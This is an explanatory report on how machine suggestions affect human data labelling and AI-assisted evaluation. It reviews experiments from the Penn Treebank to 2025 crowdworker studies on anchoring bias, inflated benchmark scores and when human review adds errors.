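# Machine help in data labelling: what earlier practice tells us about AI-assisted evaluation

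## How models came to take part in labelling

Labelled data is data with answers attached, such as a photograph with an outline around each pedestrian, a sentence with the word class of every word, or a website comment marked "abusive" or "not abusive". Supervised learning, one of the most common kinds of machine learning, uses such data. A program works through many labelled examples and adjusts itself until its answers come close to the labels. It can then label items that no person has looked at. Developers also need labelled data for testing, since they cannot count a system's mistakes without knowing the right answers.

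A label is the answer attached to an item. The person who supplies it is called an annotator, or a rater if an AI system produced the item. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, list three kinds of work commonly counted as annotation: labelling in the narrow sense, producing new data such as captions, and judging an item by a rubric or by preference, as when a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. On that view, grading a chatbot is a form of data annotation and has much in common with marking parts of speech in a newspaper article.

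### Who labels, and what it costs

University researchers and their assistants did much of the early labelling. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues showed that the pooled answers of several non-experts could match expert quality on a range of language tasks. Crowdsourcing then spread widely, as Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Crowdworkers sign up on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and do small tasks for small payments.

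Labelling has also become an industry, and pay varies widely. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, and developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress. Professionals who teach and grade models in their own field earn much more. The startup Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters have offered lawyers far more than that, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

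People label slowly, so the cost of even cheap labels adds up. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people paid to check single sentences from a chatbot for factual accuracy got through about 25 an hour. At that speed, one pass over a million sentences takes some 40,000 hours, and most project teams want more than one opinion per item. Experts are better but scarcer, and seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said constraints such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

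Rare items are even harder to collect. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its filter for hateful, violent and sexual text. In a sample of prompts from real users, about one in 5,900 (0.017%) contained hateful threats. An annotator reading prompts at random would have to read nearly 600,000 to find a hundred examples.

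Language models have not ended the shortage of labelled data, according to people who work with language data. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 practitioners around the turn of 2025. Of the 138 who had run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the lack of it remains a limiting factor. Only 30% thought that training data written by generative AI was a viable substitute in their own tasks.

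### How people measure the quality of labels

The direct way to measure quality is to compare labels with the right answers. A gold label is one that a project treats as correct when it scores other labels, and accuracy is the share of those labels that match the gold labels. Gold labels usually come from experts or especially careful annotators. They usually cover only part of the data because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, a team that already had the true answer for every item would not need annotators.

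So teams lean on something easier to get. They give the same items to two or more annotators and measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often the annotators choose the same label. The raw percentage flatters everybody when one label is very common, because two people who mostly say "not abusive" will mostly agree whatever they read. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the usual correction for two annotators, Cohen's kappa:

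κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

An invented example shows what kappa leaves out. In a set of 100 comments, ten are abusive according to the gold labels. Six of those ten contain swear words, and the other four are politely worded threats. Five harmless comments about a football match also contain swear words. Two tired annotators, Anna and Ben, judge comments by whether they contain swear words. Anna flags all eleven that do. Ben overlooks one of the football comments and flags the other ten.

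Anna and Ben agree on 99 comments out of 100. By chance, they would both flag a comment with probability 0.11 × 0.10 and both pass it with probability 0.89 × 0.90, so Pₑ is about 0.81. Kappa is therefore about 0.95, which is in the top band, "almost perfect", of the verbal scale that researchers commonly use. Yet Anna and Ben both missed the same four of the ten abusive comments.

Accuracy hardly reveals the problem either. Anna's labels match the gold labels on 91 comments and Ben's on 92, but a person who passed every comment unread would match on 90. The problem is clear from their recall, which is 60%. Recall is the share of all relevant items that a search or review has found.

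Several of the researchers in Harvey and colleagues' interviews blamed errors on shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Most of those who had managed annotation projects still tried to reach high agreement between annotators, partly because they felt that outsiders would not accept their data without it. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues changed their audits to get round the accuracy problem. For each category of content, their auditors re-labelled ten samples that annotators had flagged, to catch false alarms, and ten that the model rated as more likely than not to be undesired, to estimate recall.

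A model can also lead annotators to make the same mistake. Christopher Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011) discusses word-class labels that annotators produced by starting from an automatic tagger's output. Manning suggests that some of the agreement between two annotators presumably came from both adopting the tagger's conventions. If so, a model's help can raise agreement without making the labels more correct, and a team that tracks only agreement will mistake this for an improvement.

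Gold labels have their own weakness because people make them. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed that certain items in their data were truly ambiguous, but they had to choose a single gold label anyway because the next step of the project required one. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with a particular set of gold labels, and it helps to know who made them and how.

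### Four jobs for a model

Suppose a website already has a mediocre filter for abusive comments and wants labelled data to train a better one. The old filter could help the annotators in four ways.

A model could suggest labels for annotators to check, an arrangement known as pre-labelling. For example, a filter marks each comment as abusive or harmless, and an annotator accepts or corrects the mark. The annotator has less to do, but seeing the filter's answer before forming a view can lead to anchoring, where a suggested answer shifts a person's own judgment towards it.

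In active learning, a model picks the comments that people label next, typically those with the least certain predictions, and developers retrain it on the results. Markov and colleagues mixed uncertain items with high-scoring and random ones, which brought in up to 22 times as many undesired samples for the rare categories.

A model could serve as an opponent. In adversarial data collection, people try to write abusive comments that the model will miss, and other people confirm that the comments are abusive. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators did this for hate speech over four rounds, which yielded about 40,000 entries and models that were progressively harder to trick.

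Models could also check labels. Markov and colleagues split their labelled data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the half it had not seen. They flagged items where the model disagreed with the label, then audited a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged items. Some later projects replace the human checker with an AI verifier, a model trained to accept or reject labels.

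The risks depend on the model's job. A bad suggestion can mislead the person who reads it. A model that chooses items badly can keep a whole type of abuse out of the data, which careful annotation can't fix. A model used as an opponent skews the data towards its own weaknesses, and one used as a checker will miss errors that come from blind spots it shares with the annotators. One project can run all of these risks at once, and OpenAI's nearly did. Its team used a model to choose items and find doubtful labels, and had people attack the filter to find phrases that misled it.

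Programs were suggesting labels before they learned anything from data. In the 1970s, a program based on hand-written rules assigned word classes to the Brown Corpus, a collection of a million words of American English. It was right about 77% of the time, according to Garside (1984), and people had to correct the rest. Garside's group at Lancaster, with colleagues in Oslo and Bergen, wanted to do better on a matching collection of British English, to save manual work and make the labels more consistent. Their program listed the possible classes for each word, then used the context to choose among them. The choice depended on the probability that one word class follows another. The group took these probabilities from the Brown Corpus, which had been labelled by then, so labels from one project were used to build a model that helped label the next.

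People increasingly validate or correct labels from language models instead of writing every label themselves, according to *DALL* (2026), which describes a labelling system that combines such models with active learning.

Some crowdworkers also use language models without being asked to. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers had noticed answers written by a language model. The true share of affected studies may well be higher, since more experienced researchers reported such answers more often and no reliable detector exists. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI on parts of the questionnaire. The survey covers written answers, not tick-box ones, so it gives no rate for ordinary labelling. But its findings mean that a "human" baseline collected online in recent years may include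 unrecorded machine help.

### From labelling to AI-assisted evaluation

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have a related plan called AI-assisted evaluation, in which people judge an AI system's output with another model's help. The helper might point out flaws in an answer or look up evidence for it. They want this because developers train chatbots partly on human verdicts, and a long computer program or a technical argument may be too hard for a rater to judge alone. Jain and colleagues, working at Google DeepMind, warn that unreliable verdicts can then reward answers that merely look good. Two proposals from 2018, recursive reward modelling and debate, would use AI systems to help people judge work that they could not judge by themselves.

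Much of this looks familiar when compared with the four jobs. The comparison raises two questions. The first is how much of AI-assisted evaluation was already ordinary practice among people who label data. The second is what we can predict about its reliability from the older record, which contains actual error rates. The second question is harder to answer, because researchers could measure the older systems only by scoring them against gold labels, which people could produce with enough effort. Where no person can reliably judge the output, there are no gold labels to score against.

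The cases with the best documentation run from the late 1980s to the present:

- **1989–1992:** Annotators on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, correct word classes that a program has assigned. The project also runs an experiment comparing this with labelling by hand.
- **From about 2010:** Lawyers in large American lawsuits use models to find the relevant documents among collections too big to read.
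- **From the late 2010s:** Technology companies sell labelling tools in which a model chooses items for people and labels the easy ones itself.
- **From 2020:** On Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook's researchers started, people write examples to fool a model.
- **2023–2025:** Meta builds its Segment Anything datasets, collections of images and video with outlined objects, and hands models a growing part of the work.
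- **2024–2025:** The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, use the failures of leading models to decide which questions to keep.
- **2024–2025:** OpenAI and Google DeepMind test AI help for people who judge chatbot answers.
- **2025:** Researchers run two new experiments on people who check AI suggestions, some 35 years after the one at the Penn Treebank.

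## The Penn Treebank: correcting a machine's labels

The Penn Treebank is a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English. Between 1989 and 1992, a team at the University of Pennsylvania labelled each word with one of 36 word classes, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". They pre-labelled the words with PARTS, a program from AT&T Bell Labs.

Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, in their 1993 journal article on the project, give the example of a 32-word sentence that begins "Battle-tested Japanese industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". PARTS had labelled "Battle-tested" and "Japanese" as proper nouns. An annotator changed both to adjectives and also corrected the labels of "buck", "up" and, later in the sentence, "samurai". To change a label, the annotator had to move the cursor to the word and type a new code, whereas accepting a label required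 no action.

Five mistakes in 32 words is above the usual rate at this stage, which was about 7–9% of labels. PARTS mislabelled only 3–5% of words when using its own list of word classes, but converting its labels to the Treebank's list added about four percentage points. For example, "buck" needed changing because the Treebank separates infinitives from present-tense verbs and PARTS did not.

### The 1990 experiment

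At the start of the project, the team tested whether correcting a machine's labels was better than labelling by hand. *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English* (Marcus, Santorini and Magerman, 1990) describes the test. Four annotators, each with at least a year of graduate training in linguistics, did both tasks. They practised correcting for 15 hours and then labelling by hand for six.

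The annotators worked on eight texts of about 2,000 words each from the Brown Corpus: two government documents, two texts on natural science, two pieces of science fiction and two of humour. Each annotator labelled one text of each kind by hand, then corrected PARTS's labels on the other four. Everyone had the same texts for each method, though in different orders. To count errors, the team compared the results with gold labels for the eight texts.

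| | By hand | Correcting | Correcting, without one odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per 1,000 words | about 40 min | about 20 min | – |
| Mean disagreement between two annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Mean error against the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The times leave out one annotator, who had not finished when the team calculated them. The odd text was about natural science and contained many instances of a symbol standing in for chemical and other formulas. No guideline covered the symbol, so the annotators put it in different word classes. (The journal article gives 3.4% instead of 3.0% for the last error figure.)

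The team decided to correct the machine's labels. At these speeds, 4.5 million words take about 3,000 hours to label by hand and about 1,500 to correct. Projects for German, French and Arabic later used the same method, according to *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

The gain in speed is convincing. Working time was much more strongly related to the method than to the annotator or the kind of text, and annotators later averaged 18 minutes per 1,000 words while correcting about 400,000 words. But the experiment probably overstated the gain slightly. All the annotators labelled by hand first, so they had about 8,000 words of extra practice by the time they started correcting. They also had more than twice as much training in correcting as in labelling by hand.

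The gain in accuracy is much less certain, because people corrected different texts from the ones they labelled by hand. The corrected texts were probably easier, since PARTS's labels disagreed with the benchmark on only 7.8% of their words, compared with 9.6% in the hand-labelled texts. If texts that were harder for the program were harder for people in the same proportion, the annotators' error rate by hand would have been about 4.4% on the corrected texts (5.4 × 7.8 / 9.6), close to the 4.0% they reached by correcting. Leaving out the odd text widens the gap again, but the team left it out of the correcting results only, and kept the other natural science text in the hand-labelling results.

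The benchmark is also a problem, because it was itself a corrected set of labels. The team made it by converting the Brown Corpus's existing labels to the Treebank's word classes and correcting the result by hand. PARTS was also trained on the Brown Corpus, according to Fort and Sagot's *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010). If the Brown Corpus had a questionable label that the team had not fixed, PARTS could well suggest the same one, and an annotator who accepted it would be marked correct. An annotator working by hand would have had to choose that label independently to be marked correct.

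The annotators were not neutral either. One had designed the list of word classes, and three of the four had the same initials as the paper's three authors.

In the finished Treebank, past participles are often labelled as past-tense verbs. Christopher Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, suspects that the program made many of these errors and an annotator failed to correct them. The team let annotators give a word two labels when they could not decide between them, but only 147 words have two. Manning concludes that in most unclear cases the annotator either chose a label arbitrarily or accepted the program's.

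Mistakes like these are hard to see in a test score, because the training labels and the test labels share them. Manning wrote a couple of hundred rules to fix common errors and inconsistencies in the Treebank, then retrained a tagger (a program that assigns word classes) on the improved labels. Its score on the old test labels fell slightly, from 97.28% to 97.21%. When he fixed the test labels as well, it scored 97.75%.

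### A tagger scored on its own corrected output

Researchers compare taggers by scoring them against gold labels, which people often make by correcting a tagger's output. If the annotators leave too many of its mistakes uncorrected, that tagger will later score higher than it should. Berzak and colleagues measured how much this raises the score.

They recruited five MIT students, who had trained for two months and then labelled similar sentences for another five. The test material was 360 sentences, with 6,979 words, from essays by learners of English. The students labelled word classes and grammatical structure, meaning which other word each word depends on and how. For each sentence, the researchers assigned students at random to make three competing sets of gold labels:

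- **Human-based:** One student labelled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result.
- **Turbo-based:** A third student reviewed labels from the Turbo tagger and the Turbo parser, a program that works out grammatical structure.
- **Stanford-based:** A fourth student reviewed labels from the Stanford tagger and a parser called RBG.

The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels in front of them. They also had to respond to a mark on every line, so nobody could approve a label just by scrolling past it, as the Treebank's annotators could. Even so, the reviewers' labels favoured whichever program they had started from. These are the two taggers' scores for word classes:

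| Gold labels | Turbo tagger | Stanford tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 95.32% | 95.59% |
| Turbo-based | 97.62% | 96.64% |
| Stanford-based | 96.43% | 97.76% |

The Turbo tagger makes about 47 mistakes per 1,000 words when scored against the human-based labels, but only about 24 when scored against the Turbo-based labels. Its output is the same both times, so scoring against the Turbo-based labels misses nearly half of the errors found with the human-based ones.

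Which tagger looks better also depends on the gold labels. Stanford is slightly ahead on the human-based labels and leads by 1.3 points on the Stanford-based ones, while Turbo leads by a point on the Turbo-based ones. These last two leads are large for tagging. In Manning's tests, the improved Stanford tagger he described in 2011 scored 97.28%, only 0.13 points more than the 2003 version's 97.15%.

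Each tagger also scored about a point higher on labels made from the other tagger's output than on the human-based labels. The two taggers make some of the same choices, so annotators biased towards one are also biased towards the other. Testing a tagger on labels made with a different tagger therefore removes only part of the advantage. The inflation was larger for grammatical structure, where the Turbo parser's score rose from 82.3% on the human-based labels to 89.2% on the Turbo-based ones.

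However, a reviewer who left an apparent error alone may have been right to do so, because the tagger's label was correct and the person who started from scratch was wrong. To check, Berzak and colleagues had the student who had not yet worked on a sentence rank the competing labels without knowing where they came from.

The human-based and Turbo-based labels differed on the word class of 199 words. The judges preferred the human-based label for 128 of them (64%) and the Turbo-based label for 71. When they compared the human-based labels with the Stanford-based ones, they preferred the human-based label for 114 words and the Stanford-based label for 87, a difference that could be due to chance.

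If the judges were right, starting from Turbo's output added a net 57 errors in nearly 7,000 words, or about 0.8%. The tagger's score rose by much more, 2.3 points. Scoring the tagger on the Turbo-based labels counts most of the disputed words in its favour, including those it tagged correctly. So labels made by correcting a program's output can be nearly as good as labels made from scratch and still be a poor test of that program.

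The judges' choices also depended on whether the two taggers agreed. When a reviewer had approved a label that only Turbo suggested, and the human-based label was different, the judges preferred the human-based label in 41 of 48 cases. For labels that only the Stanford tagger suggested, they preferred the human-based label in 31 of 42 cases. But when both taggers suggested the same label and the human-based label was different, the judges preferred the human-based label in only about half the cases (126 of 243).

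Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise in which people review the labels on which several programs agree and do the rest from scratch. This should keep much of the gain in speed, but it might still reduce quality somewhat on grammatical structure. Even when both parsers agreed on which word depends on which, the judges preferred the human-based answer in 58% of cases.

One serious objection to the comparison of quality is that two people had worked on each human-based label, but only one on each label that started from a program. In the 1990 experiment, one person did the work under both methods. Some of the judges' preference may therefore reflect the extra person, and the experiment did not test a program's output with two reviewers. The objection does not apply to the inflated scores, because the Turbo-based and Stanford-based labels had one reviewer each and still favoured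 different taggers.

Berzak and colleagues also had pairs of students label 300 sentences from the Penn Treebank without any suggestions. The pairs agreed on 94.8% of the word classes, and on 95.7% after other students had independently reviewed each version. In 1990, Marcus and his co-authors' annotators had agreed on 96.5% when correcting PARTS's labels (excluding the odd text), although they were new to the work. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Manning's suspicion that some of the 1990 annotators' agreement came from the program.

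### A study that found no loss of quality

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) reached a more positive conclusion in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. They were about to label the grammatical structure of two million words of Czech and wanted to know whether annotators should start from a parser's output.

Their design avoids two weaknesses of the 1990 experiment. Four annotators worked in two pairs of similar experience on eight texts of 1,250 words each. For every text, one pair corrected the parser's output while the other started from scratch, so nobody saw the same text twice. The pairs swapped methods between texts. To make the gold labels, the team compared all four versions of each text, and the people who set the guidelines settled the disagreements.

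Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as correcting the parser's output, but accuracy hardly differed. When the annotators had no other aids, they correctly identified which word each word depended on 96.5% of the time with either method. When they also had to label the type of relation correctly, they scored 95.0% with the parser and 94.5% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Annotators agreed with each other more when they used the parser, which the researchers attributed to its influence on their judgments.

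They estimated that one pass over the two million words would take 3,400 hours instead of 5,400. The estimate assumes that annotators also have automatic consistency checks and can see an existing, related analysis of the same sentence. These two aids improved accuracy more than the parser's suggestions did. When annotators had both, they were more accurate whether or not they started from the parser's output. Without the parser, their accuracy on structure and relations together rose from 94.5% to 96.8%.

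This result differs from Berzak and colleagues' partly because the two teams measured different things. Mikulová and colleagues counted the annotators' mistakes. They did not check whether the parser had made the same mistakes, or compare the parser's scores against labels made by each method. An annotator who corrects a program's labels may make as many mistakes as one who starts from scratch, but they may be different mistakes.

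Fort and Sagot had two annotators label word classes in 50 sentences from the Penn Treebank by hand. The annotators later corrected taggers' suggestions for the same sentences. Half of the suggestions came from a good tagger (96.4% accurate) and half from a poor one (81.6%).

On the good tagger's sentences, the more expert annotator was about as accurate correcting its suggestions (98.2%) as labelling by hand (98.4%). But the annotator's mistakes by hand were mostly scattered, whereas when correcting the good tagger they labelled four past participles as adjectives, an error the tagger tended to make. The other annotator made the same kind of error four times when correcting that tagger. Chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators was 0.98 on these sentences, compared with 0.95 on the sentences they labelled by hand.

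The numbers are small, at about 500 words for each tagger, and the less expert annotator often confused participles with adjectives when working by hand too. But the pattern matters for anyone who trains a model on such labels, because the model can learn a systematic mistake as though it were a rule. A second annotator who sees the same suggestion may well accept the mistake too. Scattered mistakes are less harmful because they tend to cancel out over many examples, and a second annotator will often catch them.

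### When suggestions help and when they hurt

The quality of the suggestions is another likely reason for the difference, since annotators who see fewer wrong suggestions have fewer chances to accept one. Mikulová and colleagues picked the parser with the best published results for Czech, which got both the structure and the relation right for about 91% of words on its usual test data and somewhat less in the experiment. The Turbo parser scored 82% on the learners' essays, which contained grammatical errors and were unlike the text it was trained on.

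Fort and Sagot's test of a poor tagger, which labelled 81.6% of words correctly, shows that bad suggestions can do harm without anybody noticing. The expert's accuracy fell from 98.1% when labelling by hand to 95.8% when correcting this tagger's labels. Some of the mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot could explain them only by a lapse of concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. Yet the poor tagger saved almost as much time as the good one, which cut the time for ten sentences to about 2.5 minutes, from 7.5 minutes by hand for one annotator and 11.5 for the other. Of the eight taggers that Fort and Sagot tried, only the worst, which labelled 66.5% of words correctly, made the work significantly slower. A manager who tracked only speed would therefore see no reason to replace the poor tagger.

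The annotator's expertise matters as well. The less expert of Fort and Sagot's two annotators became more accurate with both taggers, going from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good one and from 94.6% to 95.2% with the poor one. Some of this gain may come from practice, since both people had labelled the same sentences before. The expert gained nothing from the good tagger and lost accuracy with the poor one. Berzak and colleagues' students were still biased towards the programs' suggestions after seven months of experience, so training does not make people immune.

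Other studies mostly agree that suggestions don't ruin the labels, though they disagree about speed:

- Skjærholt (2013), in *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, timed two trained linguists who were labelling the grammatical structure of Norwegian. The best of three parsers cut their time to about a quarter of what they needed with almost no help. They agreed about equally often on which word depends on which, whichever parser they had. Agreement on the type of relation rose a little with better parsers, and Skjærholt warns that such a rise could mean better labels or more bias.
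- Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder, in *Assessing the benefits of partial automatic pre-labeling for frame-semantic annotation*, studied a harder task, in which annotators label the kind of situation that a word evokes. Suggestions improved quality, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that they saved time.
- Rehbein, Ruppenhofer and Sporleder concluded in a later article, from 2012, that even incorrect suggestions "do not corrupt the human annotators", in a passage that *GiesKaNe* (2025) quotes. *GiesKaNe*, which describes a labelled collection of texts, adds a worry of its own: a program that keeps making the same suggestion could gradually override the written guidelines.

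People may also keep a machine's label partly because accepting it is usually less work than replacing it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people were less likely to revise an AI suggestion when they had to supply the correction.

### Scoring the labels

All of these conclusions depend on what the researchers counted as correct. Fort and Sagot used the Penn Treebank's own labels as their answer key, and people had made those labels by correcting a tagger's output. In places, Fort and Sagot thought the expert's hand-made labels were better than the key.

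*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the study, 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a model's help. The X-rays and the model's training labels came from the same public collection. The students scored 60.4% without help and 65.3% with it, measured against the collection's labels.

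A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the 50 images and rated 23 of them as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. On the other 27, the model's help raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original improvement had come from the 23 doubtful images, where the model's help moved students' answers towards the collection's label.

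The new grades may not be better than the old ones. The three graders agreed only slightly before they discussed the images, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. Some of the students' apparent improvement in diagnosis may have come from learning to agree with the people who had labelled the collection.

The inflated score that Berzak and colleagues found has a counterpart in commercial machine translation today. Amazon has a collection of translations that people made by correcting an older system's output. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) compared about 24,000 of these translations, from English to Hindi, with the output of the old system and of a newer language model. The corrected text was closer to the old system's version in 55% of cases and to the newer model's in 24%, and the rest were ties. This is partly expected, since the editors' job was to fix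 mistakes rather than translate from scratch. It becomes a problem when a company uses the corrected text as the answer key for later systems.

The team trained the newer model in several ways and scored the results on 5,000 passages. Their own method, StalePO, raised the share of passages that passed all of an AI judge's quality checks by 14.9 percentage points, the most of any method. Professional translators checked 2,000 passages and found a gain of 13.8 points. But StalePO came last on three standard measures of similarity to the corrected translations, so a team that relied on those measures would have rejected its best system. StalePO scored low partly because the old corrections used formal Hindi words, while translations that follow Amazon's style guide use everyday ones, such as the English "enter" in Hindi script.

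Teams can check for this kind of bias by having people label a small sample without suggestions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes such a check for objects in photographs. Annotators tended to confirm proposed labels in the Pascal VOC dataset and for kitchen objects in the COCO dataset, but the effect was weak or absent in the KITTI dataset. The researchers attribute the difference to how ambiguous the objects look. Where the bias was real, a statistical correction reduced it by up to about half.

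## Two experiments from 2025 on people checking AI suggestions

Most of the treebank experiments had two to five annotators, which is too few to show what kinds of mistakes people tend to overlook. Two experiments published in 2025 were much larger. One had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures that were either right or wrong. The other had 410 crowdworkers label quotations that reasonable people can read differently.

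### Checking figures from company reports

Jacob Beck and three colleagues ran the larger experiment, which they describe in *Bias in the Loop*. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 1 means emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions.)

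The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI, which gave them full control over which ones were wrong. They modelled the wrong suggestions on mistakes that language models had made in the same kind of task. They already had gold labels from experts.

They varied three things at random:

- **Effort:** Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Others only had to reject it.
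- **First impressions:** The suggestions for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The other seven tables came with the same suggestions for everyone, four wrong and three right. The researchers scored only these seven.

People's chances of catching an error depended heavily on its type:

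| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that broke the task's rules | 31% |

Anyone can find a wrong digit or a value from the wrong cell by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the last type of error, a participant had to understand the rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. The rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but most participants still missed the error.

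They also did badly when a correct suggestion looked wrong. Only 21% gave the right answer on a table from BlackBerry, where they needed to know that companies can count Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The two lowest figures each seem to come from a single table, so the percentages might be quite different with other tables.

Participants judged about 67% of the suggestions correctly. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, because four of the seven were wrong. Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a manager could not have used the time spent to identify the wrong suggestions.

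Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so the result is weak evidence about better incentives. After those first three, everyone saw suggestions that were wrong more than half the time, which may have reduced any early trust.

Requiring people to type a corrected value reduced the number of corrections but did not lower accuracy. These people accepted more wrong suggestions, which the paper's abstract emphasises, but they also changed fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics and time spent.

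Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics changed more of the right suggestions but were still more accurate overall. However, the researchers could not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

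The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better by reading the tables on their own.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. Undercorrection, *u*, is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts. Overcorrection, *o*, is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer changes. If the model is wrong on a share *e* of all items, then:

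error after review = e·u + (1 − e)·o

The first term is the model's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds. The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong label replaces it with the right one. That is always true when there are only two possible labels, but with more than two, the real error can be higher.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 100 wrong (e = 10%). A reviewer accepts 40 of the wrong labels (u = 40%) and changes 90 of the 900 right ones (o = 10%). The reviewer has fixed 60 errors and added 90, so 130 labels are now wrong and the error rate has risen from 10% to 13%.

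Review helps only if the error afterwards is smaller than the model's own error:

e·u + (1 − e)·o < e

Subtracting e·u from both sides gives (1 − e)·o < e·(1 − u), which means that the reviewer must add fewer errors than they fix. Dividing by (1 − e) gives the highest overcorrection that a project can afford:

o < (1 − u) · e / (1 − e)

The fraction e / (1 − e) is the number of wrong suggestions for each right one. It shrinks as models improve, so the condition gets harder to meet. Here is what happens to the same reviewer, who misses 40% of errors and changes 10% of right labels, as the model gets better:

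| Model's error rate | Error after review | Overcorrection must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 10% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10.3% | 0.6% |

When 99% of labels are correct, a reviewer who fixes every error still lowers overall accuracy if they change more than about 1% of the correct labels.

Reviewers who notice that a model is nearly always right will probably change fewer of its labels, which reduces overcorrection, but they may also miss more of its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, cites evidence that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as an AI system becomes more accurate.

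The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. If developers fix simple slips first, the rest will be more like the rule-breaking values that 69% of people missed. With undercorrection at 69% and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, review helps only if overcorrection stays below 3.4%.

By the same formula, hiring sceptics may lead to more errors when most suggestions are right. Suppose a sceptic misses 30% of errors and changes 15% of right labels, while a more trusting colleague misses 45% and changes 10%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in the emissions experiment, the sceptic ends up with 24% errors and the colleague with 30%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic has 16% and the colleague 12%. Making people type a corrected value might also look better with a good model, since it reduces overcorrection.

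In Baltay and colleagues' study of knee X-rays, the researchers picked images so that the model was wrong on 30% of them, according to the public collection's labels. After seeing the model's answers, the students were wrong 34.7% of the time. In 15.6% of cases they agreed with a wrong answer from the model, and in 19.1% they rejected a right one. The students were more accurate with the model's help than alone, but using its answers unchanged would have been more accurate still. A study that only compares people with and without help can't detect whether the model would have done better alone.

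The result reverses when we use the radiologists' grades as the gold labels. On the 27 images the radiologists considered clear, the model was wrong on 22%, and the students were wrong on 19% after seeing its answers. Whether human review helped therefore depends on which gold labels we trust.

### Suggestions when there is no single right answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI suggestions on a more subjective task. Crowdworkers read 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose any labels that applied to each one from a list of 20, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". The researchers repeated part of the experiment with 200 quotations from conversations in Boston. In total, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, and five people labelled each quotation in each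 version of the task.

One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels from a language model, usually GPT-4, in one of three forms:

- a list of suggested tags after the quotation
- the same list, with a note that it came from AI
- labels already highlighted on the answer form.

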